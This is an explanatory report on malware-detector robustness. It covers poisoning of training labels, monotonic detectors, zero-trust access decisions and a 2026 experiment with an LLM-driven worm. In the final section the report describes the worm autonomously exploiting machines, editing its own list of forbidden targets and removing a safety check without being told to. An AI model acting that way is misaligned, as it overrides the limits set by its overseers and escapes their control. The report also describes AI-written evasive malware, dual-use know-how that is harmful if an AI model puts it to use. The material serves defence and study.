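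The most lightly altered samples with wrong labels did the most damage. Without the filter, they lowered the share of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%, while heavily altered ones lowered it to 93.1%. Dolejš and colleagues describe the lightly altered samples as easy to filter too, but the 95.6% figure does not apply to them. Part of the drop to 86.0% may come from a stricter threshold, because the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the model's ability to rank malware above harmless files, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed.

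The filter also kept out 15.5% of the clean files. This is a problem for active learning, which selects files that the detector is unsure of. Models are likely to disagree about many of the same files, so a strict filter may reject the samples the detector would learn most from. Unless someone examines those samples by hand, the vendor loses them.

General-purpose defences against poisoning did poorly in the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues. They tried six, most of which remove training samples that look abnormal, and the attack still succeeded at least 82% of the time. The planted files closely resembled ordinary ones, which left little for these defences to find. The researchers recommend changes in how vendors collect data instead:

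- recording where each file came from, and keeping public submissions apart from trusted sources
- limiting the number or influence of near-identical files
- running or manually inspecting files when antivirus products disagree about them or their labels change suddenly.

These measures address the way the attack works, but the researchers have not yet tested them against it.

Human inspection is limited by the number of files analysts can check. In most of the experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, a drift detector picks the 500 most unusual new files and an analyst checks them. An attacker then has to fool the malware detector and keep the file out of those 500. The researchers found that, in some cases, an attack that worked on the malware detector did not work well on the drift detector, so the second check has some value.

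A vendor can also hold back from training a set of altered malware with trusted labels, then test every new version of the detector on it before release. Such a test would have immediately exposed the poisoned detector in Košťál and Jureček's experiment, although its F1 score looked normal.

### Who pays for each round

Labelling takes defenders a lot of time and has to be repeated. If an analyst needed an hour per app, the 400 labels a month in the three-year test would occupy two or three people full time. Li and colleagues call annotation the main obstacle to periodic retraining, and their Windows detector realigns itself every month so that it needs fewer labels. Other methods reduce the work of retraining itself. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one that retrains on a selection of typical and unusual old samples.

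Producing altered malware also takes time. Rullo needed about 655 minutes (11 hours) to run 11 attacks on five samples of a single malware family. At that rate, the 57 families in the study would take about 26 days. This excludes sandbox tests to check that the altered files still work, which a defender can skip if the files are only for training. The number of files an attack will produce is also unpredictable. From the 285 original samples, one attack produced 2,443 altered files and another produced seven.

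The attacker's costs can be modest. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that Kyle Avery of Outflank, a company that tests organisations' defences, spent three months and about $1,500 training an open language model to write malware that evades Microsoft's endpoint product. About 8% of its attempts succeeded completely. Avery's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) puts the computing cost at $250 for the first stage of training and $1,100 for the second, so the main expense was three months of skilled work. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the same result would probably take less effort today.

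Both sides can reuse their work. An attacker can use one policy on many malware samples and against many detectors, and a vendor can send one update to all its customers. Retraining also makes more work for the attacker, because the fixed policies in the three-year test became almost useless against detectors that had trained on similar attacks.

However, the timing of the costs favours the attacker. A vendor has to pay for labels, altered samples and testing every month, whether or not anyone is attacking its detector. An attacker has to spend more only when the current method stops working, and can tell from the detector's verdicts when that happens. Hardening also affects customers, because the detector misses some ordinary malware and raises more false alarms.

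Robust active learning is still worthwhile against attackers who reuse old tools, as many do. It is less worthwhile against an attacker who keeps collecting new code, because each addition to the capability set can reopen a gap that the vendor has already closed. This will continue for as long as adding harmless code to malware can lower its score.

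## Detectors built so that added code cannot lower the score

A monotonic detector's score can rise or stay the same when an attacker adds features to a program, but it can never fall. Adding harmless code to malware therefore cannot help it escape detection. Unlike a hardened detector, a monotonic detector needs no altered malware for training, and a short proof shows that it resists added code.

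### The definition and the proof

Write x ≤ x′ when every number in the feature list x′ is at least as large as the corresponding number in x. A model f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose the detector flags a malware sample z, so that f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, and an attacker turns z into z′ by adding material.

1. If additions to a program can only raise its features, then φ(z) ≤ φ(z′).
2. Because f is monotonic, f(φ(z)) ≤ f(φ(z′)).
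3. The original score was at least τ, so f(φ(z′)) ≥ τ, and the detector flags z′ too.

The argument holds however much code the attacker adds and however well the attacker knows the model. It also covers harmless code written after the vendor trained the detector, the kind of new capability that undid most of the protection in McFadden and colleagues' tests. But it does not cover malware that the detector missed before the attacker added any code, and it holds only if the features are monotonic as well as the model.

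### The scoring example without negative weights

In the earlier example, an attacker hid malware by adding two features with negative weights. The simplest monotonic detector has no negative weights, so those two features now have zero weight. The threshold is still 1.

| Program | Score with negative weights | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 2.0 (caught) | 2.0 (caught) |
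| Malware with the two added features | 0.9 (missed) | 2.0 (caught) |
| Harmless program with the same two features | 0.4 (cleared) | 1.5 (false alarm) |

A higher threshold would clear the harmless program but miss some ordinary malware. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain that such a model uses evidence of harmlessness during training to set the threshold, but does not use that evidence when it scores a file.

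A monotonic detector cannot flag some malware without also flagging a harmless program. This happens when the harmless program has every feature of the malware and a few more, because its score must then be at least as high. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) found this problem with 32% of Android malware when detectors used the customary 10,000 features. The figure fell to 3% when they used every feature string in an app, because a longer list is more likely to contain a feature that the malware has and the harmless program lacks.

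### Finding features that can only rise

Many common features, including byte proportions, fail the first step of the proof because an attacker can lower them by adding material.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which way an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of features from an earlier Windows detector. They kept eight categories, one only in part. They kept file operations because an attacker can easily open extra files but may break the malware by removing an operation it needs. They excluded network addresses because an attacker can move to another server.

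Incer and colleagues also redesigned some features to make them monotonic. The original detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, so an attacker could switch one feature off by changing packers. They replaced these with a single feature that records whether the program uses any packer. They also reversed the feature for digital signatures, so that it equals 1 when a particular trusted company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can strip a signature, which raises the feature, but should be unable to obtain the company's signature to lower it.

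### How ERDALT learns such features

Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge and discards a lot of information. ERDALT, a framework by Gimenez and colleagues at the research centres Inria and CISPA, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks instead.

The framework starts from a set M of program changes that the attacker can make. The notation P ⪯ P′ means that some sequence of these changes turns program P into P′. A detector is robust against M if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ with P ⪯ P′. This definition doesn't limit the size of a change, and M can include substitutions as well as additions.

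Suppose an attacker can replace a call to one Windows function with a call to another that does the same job, and vice versa. Each replacement lowers one function's count by 1 and raises the other's by 1. Neither count is monotonic, because the attacker can lower either one, but their sum does not change, so a detector can safely use the sum.

ERDALT finds such combinations with a linear layer, L, which turns the original features into weighted sums. For each example attack, the developer calculates the perturbation vector δ, which is the list of changes in the features, here −1 and +1. Training pushes the layer towards weights for which no entry of L(δ) is negative. Because L is linear, a sequence of changes shifts its output by

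L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ),

and a sum of non-negative terms cannot be negative. A monotonic neural network then scores the output, and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

This is guaranteed only if the developer knows every perturbation vector an attacker could produce and the number of vectors is finite. In practice, ERDALT learns from a sample of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues call it "not certifiably robust but only empirically robust".

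They also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. The monotonic detector can simply use the robust detector's verdict as its only feature. No permitted change can turn that verdict from malicious to harmless, so the feature never falls. The result shows that monotonic detectors need not be inaccurate in principle, but it does not help in finding the right features.

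### What the ERDALT experiments found

Gimenez and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs, then tested them on 550 malware families that were not in the training data. For each detector, they took 200 malware samples that it had caught and ran eight black-box attacks on them, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The last column of the table gives the share of these samples that none of the attacks disguised.

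The researchers report detection as an AUC, the chance that a random malware sample scores higher than a random harmless file. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers do not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work at the strict thresholds that products need.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Still caught after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
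| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | EMBER, a standard set of over 2,000 | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER features that no example attack lowered | 86.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | Combinations of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |

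Only the detector in the second row comes with a guarantee, which assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. The guarantee reduced the AUC by 16 percentage points. Under attack, the detector caught two more of the 200 samples than ordinary trees with the same features, a hardly measurable difference. However, the attacks stopped after a minute, which makes them a weak test, because a guarantee is most useful against an attacker who keeps trying.

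With the EMBER features, the monotonic trees were no harder to evade than ordinary ones. EMBER includes byte proportions, which can fall when code is added, so the proof that added code cannot lower the score does not apply.

ERDALT withstood more attacks than the ordinary neural network with no loss of AUC. Adversarially trained trees resisted about 95% of the attacks and had a higher AUC, 97.6%. The researchers' figures therefore do not support the claim in Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack but cut the AUC to 85.5%. Aditya Sood of the network security company Aryaka told Help Net Security that ERDALT was a step forward but not foolproof, and should be one layer among several.

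### Earlier detectors and Microsoft Defender

Incer and colleagues trained detectors on programs that VirusTotal had scanned before a certain date, tested them on programs scanned just afterwards, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%.

Running both detectors and flagging a file if either one did recovered most of this loss. With stricter thresholds to limit false alarms, the pair caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1.1%. The monotonic detector caught 56% of malware, and attackers could not disguise those files with the changes classed as easy. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, which could still be altered to evade it.

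Several groups worked on the idea in 2018. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* started from a fully monotonic network and tried to recover accuracy by relaxing the constraint. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* extended the guarantee from added code to added behaviour. It applied monotonicity to the record of a running program, so each new line can raise the program's score but not lower it.

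Microsoft put its first monotonic models into the cloud service behind Defender's antivirus in late 2018, citing the work by Incer and colleagues, and later had three in use. They run alongside Microsoft's ordinary models, which detect more malware overall. One monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models missed. Microsoft does not give that model's false positive rate. It also does not say how much of this malware had been altered to evade detection, so the figure does not measure how well the model resisted attack.

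Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures, whereas Incer and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot get a trusted signature. Microsoft's experience favours ignoring them. The company describes attackers who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and notes that LockerGoga, a ransomware program used against industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid signature.

### Reducing the cost

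The design of MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' Android detector, reduces the drawbacks of monotonicity. A linear model or an ordinary neural network begins by adding up the contributions of an app's features, so harmless code can cancel out malicious code. If two features of an app contribute 0.9 and 0.2 and an attacker adds one worth −0.8, the sum drops from 1.1 to 0.3, but the largest value is still 0.9.

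MalSets converts each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers, then keeps the highest value in each position across all the app's features. Adding features can raise these maxima but never lower them. A final layer with no negative weights turns the maxima into a score, so added features cannot lower the score either. Because only this layer has to be monotonic, the rest of the network can be trained without that constraint. MalSets also processes each feature as text, which lets it handle names that first appear after training.

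The researchers tested it on the same collection of Google Play apps that McFadden and colleagues used, with 400 new labels a month. The table compares four designs with and without the monotonic constraint. The attack was APG, a white-box method that could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code.

| Design | F1 score, ordinary | F1 score, monotonic | APG's success, ordinary | APG's success, monotonic |
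|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The constraint still lowers MalSets's F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets ends up slightly ahead of the ordinary neural network. Constraining only that network's output layer to non-negative weights was the worst choice, because its F1 score fell to 17.5% and APG still evaded it every time.

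### Changes outside the guarantee

An attacker, especially one with the source code, can still evade a monotonic detector by removing or rewriting the parts of the malware that raise its score. Herzog and colleagues leave removal as an open problem.

Encryption and packing are easier ways to evade these detectors, because they hide suspicious features all at once while the malware keeps working. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the defence that won a 2020 competition run by Microsoft. It combined a monotonic model with several ordinary models, signatures and checks for suspicious padding. Attackers had 50 malware samples and saw only the defence's verdicts. Adding content from harmless files never succeeded, though this was not due to the monotonic model alone. But one team evaded the defence with all 50 samples by hiding the encrypted malware inside another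 program.

Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their guarantee and point to sandboxes as the usual remedy, since packed malware has to unpack itself to run. A monotonic model can then score the behaviour that the sandbox records, provided that the malware does not detect the sandbox.

The guarantee also does not cover wholly new malware, because there is no earlier, detected version to compare it with. Monotonic detectors become less accurate over time, as other detectors do. One that Incer and colleagues trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% by June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. Monotonicity does not prevent poisoning either.

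### Proof and experiment

The success rates for hardened detectors are measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can overturn them, as happened with PAD-SMA. A monotonic detector's guarantee holds against any search method, as long as the attacker only adds material and the features behave as the proof requires.

Detectors need testing to confirm that added material never lowers a feature. Fleshman and colleagues removed the negative weights from MalConv, which cut the success rate of an attack that appends bytes from 95.4% to 0.6%, though in theory it should have fallen to zero. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and in the trained model this padding slightly raised the score. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed a feature. The researchers proposed changing the model so that padding has no effect on the score,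 but *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending material. Developers can look for such mistakes by adding material to many programs and checking whether any feature falls.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomised smoothing, which gives a different kind of guarantee. The detector classifies 50 randomly altered copies of a file's feature list and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a statistical calculation gives a distance within which no change to the features should reverse the verdict. This guarantee covers small removals as well as additions, but an attacker can exceed the distance by changing more of the program. A monotonic detector's guarantee covers unlimited additions but no removals, which suits malware better when adding code is much easier than removing it.

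Herzog and colleagues also compared the guarantee with retraining on attacked samples. They let APG alter every malware sample from January 2022 onwards, and analysts labelled some of the altered apps each month. Retraining on these cut APG's success against the ordinary version of MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5% and left that version with an F1 score of 36.7%. When the attacker also kept altering each app until analysts were unlikely to select it, the F1 score fell to 30.3%. The monotonic version scored 38.4% in both tests. Without an attack, however, the ordinary version scored 48.1%, so a vendor that switched to the monotonic version would catch less malware or raise more false alarms when nobody was trying to evade it.

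## How a zero-trust network decides who may reach what

Even a hardened detector misses some malware, so the damage also depends on what that malware can reach from the first computer it infects. On a traditional company network, it may be able to reach almost everything, because machines inside the network trust one another. A zero-trust network decides separately whether to allow each attempt to open an application, database or other resource.

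### From a trusted perimeter to individual requests

The older design places a firewall between a company's network and the internet, and gives people who log in from inside broad access. NIST compares this to an airport, where passengers mix freely at the gates once they pass the security checkpoint. Malware on an employee's laptop is already inside the network, so the firewall does little to stop it from moving between internal machines. The firewall also can't protect staff who work from home or company data in the cloud.

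Security specialists criticised this design long before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research company Forrester. The US Department of Defense published a strategy called "black core" that focused on securing individual transactions. In 2004, the Jericho Forum publicised the weaknesses of relying on one static defence around a large network.

Google applied the idea on a large scale with BeyondCorp, a project it began after intruders broke into its corporate network in 2009 and described publicly from 2014. Google stopped treating its office network as privileged. Employees reach internal applications through a proxy on the internet, which checks both the user and the device, so a laptop in the office must meet the same requirements as one in a café. Access can also depend on the device's condition, such as whether it has recent updates.

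BeyondCorp was one company's system. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, gave other organisations a general design that did not depend on particular products. It has seven principles, which in plain words are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the company's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with no more privileges than the task needs.
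4. Base each decision on current information about the user, the device and the circumstances.
5. Monitor the condition of every device, and trust none by default.
6. Check identity and permission before granting access, and keep checking during the session.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the rules.

NIST describes these as ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve. The third principle, for example, allows a check made "sometime recently" instead of immediately before the session. If malware infects a laptop after that check, the network can still grant the laptop access based on the earlier result.

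### One request, step by step

Three components handle a request for access. The policy engine decides whether to grant it, the policy administrator carries out the decision, and the policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The enforcement point is often split into an agent, which is a program on the user's laptop, and a gateway directly in front of the resource.

Suppose an employee in the personnel department wants to open the staff database from a company laptop:

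1. The agent intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine verifies the employee's identity and looks up what the employee may access. It also gathers other relevant information, such as the laptop's condition.
3. The engine grants or denies the request and records the decision.
4. If the engine grants it, the administrator sends the agent and the gateway the details they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key.
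5. The agent and the gateway open an encrypted connection, and the employee can use the database.

The database communicates only with its gateway, so another machine on the same network cannot bypass the decision by contacting the database directly. The three components also exchange instructions over a separate channel that ordinary laptops and servers cannot access.

The checks continue after the connection opens. In NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, the system periodically asks the user to log in again and requests new information about the laptop. If either check fails, the administrator can have the system limit or close the connection. Ideally, the policy engine would also approve every action within the session, such as opening a particular record, but this may cost too much. Usually, the enforcement point applies a stored set of rules and requires further checks only for certain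 actions. To see what the user is doing, it also needs access to the unencrypted traffic or reports from a system that has that access.

The location of the enforcement point affects how much of the network malware can reach. Some older databases cannot work with their own gateway, so an organisation may put one gateway in front of a group of resources, but that gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually. A web portal needs no agent on the user's device, which is convenient for contractors and personal devices. However, the portal can examine a device only when it connects and may not be able to monitor it continuously for malware.

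### What the policy engine weighs

The engine combines several kinds of information, most of which come from other systems:

| Information | Examples | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Who is asking, how they logged in, what their work requires | Account management system |
| Device health | Missing updates, unapproved software, signs of malware | Device management and endpoint detection |
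| Behaviour | Unusual hours, location or number of records | Activity logs |
| The resource | Sensitivity of the data, minimum login requirements | Rules set by those responsible for the data |
| Current threats | Newly discovered malware and vulnerabilities | Internal and external threat reports |

An engine can use this information in two ways. With fixed criteria, it grants a request only if every condition for that resource holds. With scoring, it gives each kind of information a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. If sᵢ is the rating for one kind of information, wᵢ its weight and T the threshold, the engine grants access when

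w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T.

For example, suppose a company gives up to 40 points for identity, 40 for device health and 20 for normal behaviour. The staff calendar requires 55 points and the staff database requires 90. In the fixed-criteria version, both resources require a correct login and a laptop with no reported malware, and the database also requires all current updates. In every case, an employee logs in correctly and behaves normally.

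| Condition of the laptop | Score | Access by score | Access by fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | Calendar and database | Calendar and database |
| Missing an update | 80 | Calendar only | Calendar only |
| Reported as infected | 60 | Calendar only | Neither |
| Infected, but not reported | 100 | Calendar and database | Calendar and database |

Scoring makes it easier to grant partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. But it also lets good evidence compensate for bad evidence, as in a malware detector that sums positive and negative weights. In the third row, a correct login and normal behaviour outweigh a known infection. A company can prevent this by adding a fixed rule that blocks any device with reported malware. Neither method helps in the last row, because the engine has no information about the infection.

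Engines also differ in whether they use a user's history. NIST gives the example of a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An engine that evaluates each request separately may grant all of 100 requests, since the employee is entitled to open each record. An engine that uses history can raise an alert when the daily total suddenly passes 100. It could still miss malware that copies 25 records a day, or 500 over 20 working days.

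Both kinds of engine need a period of adjustment, because a wrong setting can lock employees out of systems they need. If the company then loosens the rules too much, malware can use the wider permissions too.

### Nineteen working examples

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of official examples. NIST's cybersecurity centre worked with 24 technology companies to assemble 19 systems, or "builds", from commercial products. The laboratory simulated four companies, a branch office and a coffee shop from which remote users could connect.

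The first six builds based access mainly on the user's identity. Three of them protected only resources on the company's premises, and the other three also protected cloud resources. The remaining 13 used more advanced designs, including microsegmentation and encrypted connections set up for each approved user and resource.

One of the earliest builds, E3B1, used Microsoft's account system, then known as Azure AD, as its policy engine. NIST's *Enterprise 3 Build 1* also lists Microsoft Intune, which manages devices, and Defender for Endpoint, which detects threats on them. Other companies' products handled tasks such as vulnerability scanning and mobile phone protection.

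E3B1 verified the user and the laptop, checked the laptop's health and refused access if any check failed. It repeated the checks during a session and would "eventually" end the session after a failure. However, it did not verify the identity or health of the machine hosting the resource, so a user with a healthy laptop could connect to an infected server. The build also could not keep an unverified device off the network, and staff connected the devices by hand.

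These gaps exist partly because the team used the connections between products that vendors already offered and did not write its own. This makes the results more useful to an ordinary company, which would face the same limits, but it means E3B1 does not show the best system engineers could have built from those products.

### What the demonstrations tested

Borchert and colleagues defined 57 scenarios in eight groups. In a typical scenario, a user with a valid account uses a laptop that may or may not meet the company's rules to request a resource, and the team checks whether the system grants full, limited or no access. Others involve stolen login details, personal devices, requests between two pieces of software and users who request resources they are not entitled to.

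Four scenarios are particularly relevant to malware. In each, a request comes from a laptop that the company already suspects is compromised. The system must deny the request, then either block all further requests from that user's account or close the account's open sessions. These scenarios test how the system responds to a warning, but not whether a detector would have produced the warning.

The team excluded these four scenarios for five of the six early builds, including E3B1. It also excluded stolen login details for the first three. All the scenarios were in scope for the 13 later builds.

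None of the demonstrations that Borchert and colleagues describe involved a live adversary. The team performed some scenarios by hand and automated others. It also used Mandiant Security Validation, which imitates known attacks from virtual machines placed around the network, and set up an isolated area for running destructive malware safely. These tools can show that a control works against a chosen attack, but human intruders would also look for mistakes and routes that the test did not cover, and would change their approach after each refusal.

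The guide is therefore good evidence that organisations can assemble such systems from existing products and that the systems can enforce their rules. It does not measure how often an intruder would get past them. The project also left out industrial control systems and internet-connected devices such as cameras, many of which cannot run an agent.

### Undetected malware on an employee's laptop

Suppose the detector misses malware on the personnel employee's laptop. The malware can act through the employee's account and the laptop's approved software. The table shows how a well-configured system would handle the malware's requests before and after the laptop is reported as unhealthy.

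| What the malware tries to do | While the laptop appears healthy | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Open the finance system, which the employee may not use | Refused | Refused |
| Read 25 staff records | Granted | Refused |
| Read 500 staff records | Granted, unless the engine considers past behaviour | Refused |
| Keep using an open database session | Continues | Closed or limited |
| Read files already on the laptop | No access decision is involved | Still possible |

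The first row shows the main improvement over a trusted perimeter. Resources behind an enforcement point can stay hidden from other machines on the network, so the malware may not even be able to find the finance system.

Some identity-based systems still give every device a basic network connection, which NIST warns an attacker can use to explore the network or disrupt services. If nothing blocks traffic between devices, malware may also use this connection to attack a colleague's laptop directly. Microsegmentation is meant to close these routes.

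The main weakness is in the second row. The policy engine grants the request because the employee needs the staff database, but it may be unable to tell the employee's actions from those of malware using the same approved program. NIST acknowledges that an attacker with a personnel employee's login details and company laptop may still be able to open the staff database. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, reduces the risk from a stolen password but gives less protection against malware that waits until the employee has logged in.

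Narrow permissions limit the damage. Suppose a company has 200 applications, all behind enforcement points, and the employee may use 12 of them. Even if the detector never finds the malware, the rules keep it out of the other 188 unless it takes over another account or the zero-trust system itself. But if the company has given the employee access to 100 applications for convenience, the malware can reach all 100. Setting narrow permissions requires knowing users' roles and which systems communicate with each other, and Borchert and colleagues found that organisations often lack a clear record of these.

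Several of the demonstrated controls can reduce the damage further. A company can grant access to sensitive data only during a task, so that malware has less time to use that access. It can also block the public internet while a user has highly sensitive data open, which prevents malware from sending the data out immediately. And it can require another login to open downloaded sensitive files. Malware can wait for a better opportunity in each case, but waiting gives the defender more time to find it.

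Another design grants access only to approved applications, which the company runs in isolated compartments on the laptop. The enforcement point refuses requests from anything else, so malware outside the compartments cannot use the employee's access simply by running on the same machine. The company has to maintain the compartments on every device and keep the applications inside them secure, which NIST notes may take more effort than monitoring the devices.

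### What happens after a warning

Once the policy engine receives a report that the laptop is unhealthy, it can refuse new requests and end existing sessions, but it cannot recover records the malware has already copied. The malware keeps its access until a detector finds it, the report reaches the engine, and the enforcement point acts. If detection takes three hours and the engine updates its device health data hourly, the malware may have access for up to four hours.

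A warning may also fail to reach the policy engine. In the earliest builds, endpoint detection products usually did not connect directly to the account systems that served as policy engines, and some could pass on their findings only through device management software. In a later Microsoft-based build, one company's product could retrieve health information from Intune but could not send its own findings back, so its findings about some unhealthy devices could not reach Microsoft's account system.

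Borchert and colleagues found the same problem in systems with several policy engines, which typically do not share information. One engine may have a report that a laptop breaks the company's rules, while another has a report that its user is behaving suspiciously. Neither engine has both reports, so the malware can continue to use resources that the less informed engine controls.

### When the detector misinforms the policy engine

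Endpoint detection is one of the main sources of information about device health. NIST includes both signature-based and machine-learning malware scanning in this category. The two defences therefore partly depend on each other. Malware that evades the detector raises no alarm, and the policy engine also receives a report that the device is healthy.

NIST's *Appendix E3B5* describes a later Microsoft-based build in which Defender for Endpoint helps to identify unhealthy devices and, as one of four enforcement points, to block them. Combining these tasks allows a fast response when detection works, but a single failure can affect both.

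As a rough guide, if a company relied on the best behavioural detector that Kaya and colleagues tested on real computers, its policy engine would receive a wrong report for about half of the infections that had passed a vendor's earlier checks. Commercial products combine several methods and may do better.

Other health checks do not solve the problem. An engine can confirm that a laptop has the latest updates, an approved configuration and no unapproved software. These checks make infection less likely, but a fully updated laptop can still have malware. Two of the first six builds had even less information because they had no full endpoint protection product. For one of them, the project had no such product that worked with the policy engine.

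If the laptop's malware scanner fails, the employee's permissions are the most dependable remaining protection, because they do not require the system to recognise malware. Unusual requests or network traffic to a suspicious address can also reveal an infection. These signals come from outside the scanner, so changing a file to fool the scanner does not automatically hide them. Malware that imitates the employee's normal work may still avoid producing them.

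A company might make the detector more sensitive, but false alarms do more harm when they also cut off access. In the earlier example, a false positive rate of 1% produced about 494 false alarms per computer in a year. If each one blocked the employee's account, the employee would lose access more than once a day. Even at 0.1%, it would happen almost once a week. A company can reserve automatic blocking for the most reliable warnings and respond to weaker ones by requiring another login or limiting access to sensitive data. But this stricter threshold makes it easier for altered malware to avoid being blocked automatically.

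Adversarial training can therefore improve a zero-trust system by making one of its sources of information harder to fool. It helps only if the hardened detector keeps its false positive rate low and its warnings reach the policy engine.

### Adoption and government deadlines

In 2020, NIST surveyed the available products and concluded that they were not yet mature enough for widespread adoption. No single product provided everything an organisation needed. The 19 builds of 2025 show clear progress, but Borchert and colleagues still call for better connections between products from different vendors.

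The US government has done much to promote the adoption of zero trust. An executive order in May 2021 required federal agencies to plan a move to it. In January 2022, the White House budget office gave them until the end of September 2024 to meet a first set of goals, which included stronger logins, encrypted traffic and wide use of endpoint detection. In November 2022, the Department of Defense issued a strategy that gave it until the end of September 2027 to reach its "target level" of zero trust. This level comprises 91 of the 152 activities in its plan, and the rest belong to a later, advanced level.

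The first deadline had passed by 2026, but that does not show how many agencies met it or how well their systems would contain an intruder. An agency can complete a required activity, such as installing endpoint detection, and still give its employees overly broad permissions.

NIST expects most organisations to replace their systems gradually, combining zero trust with older perimeter defences in the meantime. Malware on an employee's laptop may then be unable to open a newly protected database but still able to reach an old file server that trusts every machine on the network. NIST suggests that attackers may concentrate on these unconverted systems and use them to get into the rest of the network.

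## An AI-driven worm in a test network of 33 machines

NIST's demonstrations showed that zero-trust systems can enforce their rules, but they did not include a live adversary. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm into a network with hardly any defences and measured how far it spread. A worm is malware that copies itself between machines without human help.

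### WannaCry's fixed exploit

In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It relied on an exploit, code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, trace the exploit to the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, and WannaCry's creators used it within two months. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion. It could have been much worse, but an accidental kill switch in the worm halted the attack after seven hours.

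A patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited had been available for months when the worm spread. The exploit did not work on patched computers, even if they had other flaws. Some older worms carried several exploits, but their authors chose these in advance, so defenders could stop such a worm by patching every flaw it targeted.

Guan and colleagues' worm has no such list. A language model examines each machine, suggests a likely weakness, writes an attack for it and tries something else if the attack fails. When an attack succeeds, the worm installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and it runs on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU). So no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account, the way Google did with PROMPTFLUX.

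The test network illustrates why patching one flaw is no longer enough. Only one of its 33 machines had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, so patching that machine would have protected the network from WannaCry. The AI worm would still have had the other 32 machines as targets.

Many of those targets also had weaknesses that software updates do not fix, such as default passwords and services that require no login. Once the worm had identified a weakness, its average success rate per machine was 55% for weaknesses of this kind and 52% for documented software flaws. Defenders therefore have to correct configuration mistakes as well as install patches.

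### How the experiment worked

The researchers simulated a company network with 20 ordinary Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines designated as having GPUs, four Windows machines and four small connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. They planted at least one weakness on each, drawing on public lists of flaws and techniques that real attackers use. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on a separate attacker machine and let it run for seven days without human guidance.

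Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers supplemented its activity logs by inspecting the machines directly for signs of a takeover and for running copies of the worm.

The researchers kept the worm in the laboratory with controls outside the virtual machines, where it could not alter them. On several occasions, the worm edited a list of forbidden targets in its own code so that it could attack a machine on the list. It also removed a safety check that had stopped some of its copies from starting. Nobody had told it to make either change, and neither let it out of the test network. Security software on an infected machine is vulnerable in the same way, because malware with administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

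### How far the worm spread

| Stage | Average machines per run, out of 33 | Success rate of attempts at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 82% |
| Gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 88% |

The longest chains of infection had seven generations, where each generation consists of copies started by the one before.

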